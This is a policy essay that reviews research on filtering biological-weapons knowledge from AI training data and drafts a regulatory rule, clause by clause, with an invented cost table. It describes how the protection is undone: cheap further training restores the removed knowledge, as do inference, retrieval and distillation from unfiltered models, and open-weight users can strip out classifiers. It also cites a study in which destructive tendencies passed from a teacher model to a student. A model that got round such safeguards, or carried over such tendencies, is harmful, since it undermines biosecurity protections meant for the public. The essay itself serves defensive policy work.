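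In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered training data in two stages to limit the computation required. They first ran a simple search for specialist terms, then sent only documents with at least two of them to a classifier. About 92 percent of documents needed no further check, and the classifier used less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model.

### What the models lost

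O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document that the term search flagged, which was 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in the final phase. For a third, they ran the classifier on the documents flagged in the final phase. It classified nearly half of these as harmless, so only 4.96 percent of all documents in that phase were removed.

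The hazardous-knowledge test was a public set of multiple-choice questions that related to biological threats but were harmless in themselves. A model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a harder version that hid the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had only minor effects on general tests and caused no clear overall loss outside biology. The tests of harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with the hazardous questions, so the experiment couldn't show how much less useful the filtered models would be to a virologist.

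Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would score 25. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction, because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points it had above chance. They found no significant loss on harmless tests with this filter, but stricter filters reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology before other subjects.

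Chen and colleagues also found that an accurate classifier can filter training data poorly. Their most accurate classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on artificial test documents. When they used it to double-check what another classifier had flagged, the trained model's hazardous score rose slightly instead of falling. A regulator who approved filters by their accuracy on test documents could have approved this one.

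Later experiments used medicine as a safe stand-in for weapons knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. An ordinary model could match the largest filtered model at medicine with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, and an ordinary model needed about one-thirtieth of the computation to match the result. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities.

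Filters work less well when developers can't tell which documents belong to the restricted subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, left half of their training documents unlabelled. Filtering then produced a model with as much knowledge of the restricted subjects as an ordinary model has after 85 percent of its training. With their own method, which stores each restricted subject in a removable part of the model, the figure was 60 percent.

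### How long the protection lasts

Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further, so the effect of filtering an open-weight model's training data has to survive further training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one such attempt costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get than computing, since the data and test they used cost over $200,000 to create.

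Protein models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and much of the relevant data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters, and performance on other proteins hardly changed. Performance on viral proteins fell, most of all in the largest models, but further training restored it for less than $80. They conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself and that governments may also have to control access to the models or the data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, also concludes that filtering alone is insufficient.

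Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made the protection last longer by regularly training the model to do worse on some of the removed text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a 20-fold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01 percent of the text used to train the model. The model's error on biology questions also rose somewhat more than with filtering alone.

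Researchers disagree about whether withheld skills become easier to restore as models improve. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld particular skills from models of chess, chemistry and ordinary text. When they restored the missing examples, a chess model learned to respond to check with 0.1 to 7.5 percent of the training a new model needed, depending on the model and the counting method. The share fell as models improved. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, by contrast, recovery took more resources as model size increased. Until researchers settle this for the largest models, a regulator should treat filtering as a delay of unknown length.

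### What a ban on the text would leave lawful

A model can infer some removed facts from related text. In an early demonstration, *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and it inferred that the city was Paris. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports that removing only the passages that state a fact didn't stop a model from learning it. To do that, the researchers had to remove everything about the subject, which was 8.5 percent of their Persian text. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games without checks. When tested on positions with a check, the models picked the human player's move from the legal replies almost as often as fully trained models did.

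These cases show that inference is possible, but building a weapon requires much more detailed knowledge than the name of a city. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, models trained on filtered data fell further behind ordinary models on the restricted subjects as model size grew to 5 billion parameters, so inference restored only part of what the filter removed.

A developer could also train its model on the outputs of another company's unfiltered model. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained a "teacher" model for a school science test, then trained small "student" models on its answers about other subjects. One student's score on the science test rose from 50 to 57 percent. With a teacher that hadn't been trained for the test, the score was 49 percent. Students from another model family gained almost nothing. A ban on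 hazardous text would cover a teacher's hazardous answers but not harmless-looking ones that carry some of the same knowledge.

The third substitute is to let the model look material up while it answers. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on hazardous questions when given a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard lowered their performance, but no combination the researchers tried withstood every attack. The researchers add that when material is easy to find, a person could find it without a model, so the added danger may be small. A more capable model could still help that person understand it.

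Banning only the text from training data would still allow a model to infer the hazardous information, look it up, or learn much of it from another model. The rule therefore has to cover the finished model as well.

### The rule, clause by clause

The numbers in these clauses are illustrative.

*1. Purpose. This rule is meant to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. Before training, developers must remove the material on the agency's schedule, or use another method that the agency has accepted as equally protective. Removal alone does not satisfy the rule.*

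The last sentence is aimed at a developer that deletes the listed documents but recovers the same knowledge another way, as insurers could after the European ban on pricing by sex. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes five levels of pathogen data, ranked by how much the data could add to a model's dangerous abilities, and the agency could base its schedule on them. Developers would have to pay for filtering and for legal advice on borderline material. The agency would have to keep the detailed schedule confidential, since it would also be a guide to what is dangerous.

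*2. Covered models. The rule covers any model trained with more than 10^23 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological data with more than 10^21. If a developer trains on another model's outputs or starts from its parameters, that model's training counts towards the total unless it already complies. Developers must keep a record of every model they use in this way.*

Without the second sentence, a developer could train a small model on the outputs of a large unfiltered one and stay below the threshold. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) supports the duty to keep records. In its experiments, a tendency towards destructive actions passed from the teacher model to the student even though the researchers had filtered the training data, so an inspector who read only the data would have missed it.

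Biological models need a lower compute threshold because they are small. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Maiwald and colleagues' largest model took about 6 × 10^21 operations to train, far below the thresholds in current AI laws. The lower threshold would cover university laboratories that have no compliance staff. The agency could limit the burden by exempting models that do poorly on a short biology test from further testing.

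*3. Result. With help from a covered model, people without specialist training must not succeed at the agency's harmless stand-in tasks more than 5 percentage points more often than people with ordinary internet access.*

This clause applies however the model acquired its knowledge, so a developer gains nothing by relying on inference. The trial is expensive mainly because it needs many participants. If about a fifth of them succeed and each group has 100 people, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 11 percentage points. The agency would need more than 500 people in each group to show that a model with no effect is within the limit. It should therefore run the trial only for models that do well on cheaper tests.

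*4. Separate tests. The agency tests what the model knows unaided, what it can do with documents and search tools, and, if the public can download it, what it can do after a fixed amount of further training. The model must pass each test. The agency also publishes its results in medicine and legitimate biology, including virology.*

The test with documents checks how the model handles material it looks up, and the test after further training checks whether the protection would disappear soon after release. Separate pass marks stop a developer from hiding one failure in an average, as State Farm's plan did. A company that runs the model on its own computers can pass the document test with its classifiers switched on, but the developer of an open-weight model can't pass that way because users can remove the classifiers. The clause could therefore prevent the release of some very capable open-weight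 models, and legislators should decide openly whether they want that.

*5. Access. The agency may inspect the filter, random samples of the removed and retained text, and the record of other models used. It may test the model with its safeguards off. It examines hazardous text only on the developer's premises.*

Several leading developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had disclosed precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Inspecting samples would expose a developer that barely applies the filter it describes. If one retained document in 10,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 30,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9999^30,000). This clause adds the cost of inspectors and of guarding the removed text, since a thief could steal hazardous material already collected in one place. The developer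 should destroy its copy of the removed text after the inspection unless it has a licence to use it.

*6. Licensed versions. The agency may license a version trained on the removed material for named researchers. The developer must keep this version on its own computers, record how researchers use it, and not train other models on its outputs.*

The restrictions stop a developer from selling the licensed version widely or using it to teach other models. Training a separate model for each group of researchers could be very expensive, but Roland and colleagues' method produces all the versions in one training run. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with removable parts for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Its performance closely matched that of five separately filtered models, which together took five times as much computation. Nobody has shown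 that the method works at the size of today's leading models or still works after their later training. It would be cheaper to give a filtered model access to a restricted library only when it works for trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

*7. Internal use. The rule applies as soon as the developer uses the model for its own work. Safety tests are exempt while the model cannot reach any system outside the test.*

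Without this clause, a company could filter the model it sells and keep an unfiltered one for its own research. The clause means the company's own biologists need a licence like everyone else, which may delay their work by weeks.

*8. Penalty. A developer that breaks the rule pays five times what it saved, plus up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The agency may suspend sales of the model. Nobody may publish a covered model's parameters until it has passed every test.*

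The fine is a multiple of the saving in order to deter developers that expect not to be caught. If the agency catches a quarter of violations, a fine of five times the saving costs a violator an expected 1.25 times the saving, even without the share of turnover. The ban on early publication is necessary because a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, however large the fine. The ban delays every open-weight release, including the harmless ones.

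*9. Review. The agency reviews the schedule, tests and limits every year, and repeats the tests on models still in service. Existing limits apply until it replaces them. Changes to the schedule apply only to training that starts at least 90 days later.*

A model that passes in 2027 may fail two years later if it has better search tools, or if new methods make the missing knowledge easier to restore. Without repeated tests, a developer could keep relying on an old pass. Developers would have to update their filters and might have to withdraw a popular model. The 90-day period protects them from restarting a training run when the agency adds a document to its list.

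### An invented budget

The table shows what the rule might cost one large developer in a year. All the figures are invented, but the cost of running the filter is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' result.

| Item | Invented cost |
|---|---|
| Running the filter (1 percent of $500 million spent on training) | $5 million |
| Experts to label documents and check the filter | $4 million |
| Fee for the agency's tests | $6 million |
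| Secure storage, records and inspections | $3 million |
| Licensed version for researchers | $10 million |
| Profit lost from customers in biology and medicine | $12 million |
| Total | $40 million |

If ten developers each paid this, the total would be $400 million a year. Assuming a biological attack would do $100 billion of damage, the rule would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of an attack by 0.4 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the actual reduction with much confidence. The lost profit is the least certain cost, and tripling it would raise the developer's total to $64 million. The budget also leaves out the delay to medical research from a weaker model, because the developer doesn't pay for that delay.

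### Would it harm medicine?

Removing hazardous biology text would probably weaken a model's ability to help with legitimate research to some extent. The same knowledge often serves vaccine research and weapons research, and Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no way to separate abilities that overlap heavily. A cautious developer might also remove far more than the schedule requires. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a strict biology filter on Wikipedia and found that it also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The evidence that harmless skills survive comes mostly from small models and multiple-choice tests, which could miss a decline in a leading model's ability to help with real research.

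The licensed versions partly address this objection, but a student or a doctor in a small hospital is unlikely to get one. So if the published medical and biology scores show a filtered model more than, say, 2 points below a comparable unfiltered one, the agency should have to narrow the schedule or explain publicly why the protection is worth the loss.

A filter could also be used for censorship. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that the same technique can remove historical events or political views, and that filtering public data affects every model trained on it. The statute should limit the schedule to biological weapons and let an independent court see the confidential part. These limits would prevent a government from using the statute to censor, though it could still pass another law to do so.

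### What about open-weight models from abroad?

An unfiltered foreign model that anyone can download would undo much of the rule's benefit once it caught up with domestic models, so the rule would be much more valuable if other large countries adopted it. In the meantime, controls on new data would help, because a foreign developer can't train on dangerous results that nobody has published. Bloomfield and colleagues propose such controls for new pathogen data and report that more than 100 researchers at a recent conference endorsed data controls to prevent the misuse of AI. These controls can't withdraw what is already public. Maiwald and colleagues showed that this gap is serious by cheaply recovering viral knowledge.

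### Why not block dangerous answers instead?

Classifiers that screen conversations with a model leave its knowledge intact, let approved biologists use that knowledge, and can be updated for a new threat without retraining the whole model. Anthropic has used a classifier for nuclear risks as well as its biology classifiers. The nuclear classifier flagged some harmless discussions of current events, but a further step that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly cleared them.

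For a model that runs only on the developer's computers, classifiers may well be the better safeguard, and their running cost is now low. Clause 1 lets the agency accept them in place of filtering. But classifiers give no protection if somebody steals the model's parameters or the developer publishes them, whereas a filtered model still lacks much of the hazardous knowledge. The agency should accept classifiers alone only from a developer that can show strong protection against theft, and should require filtering for any model whose parameters the developer plans to release.
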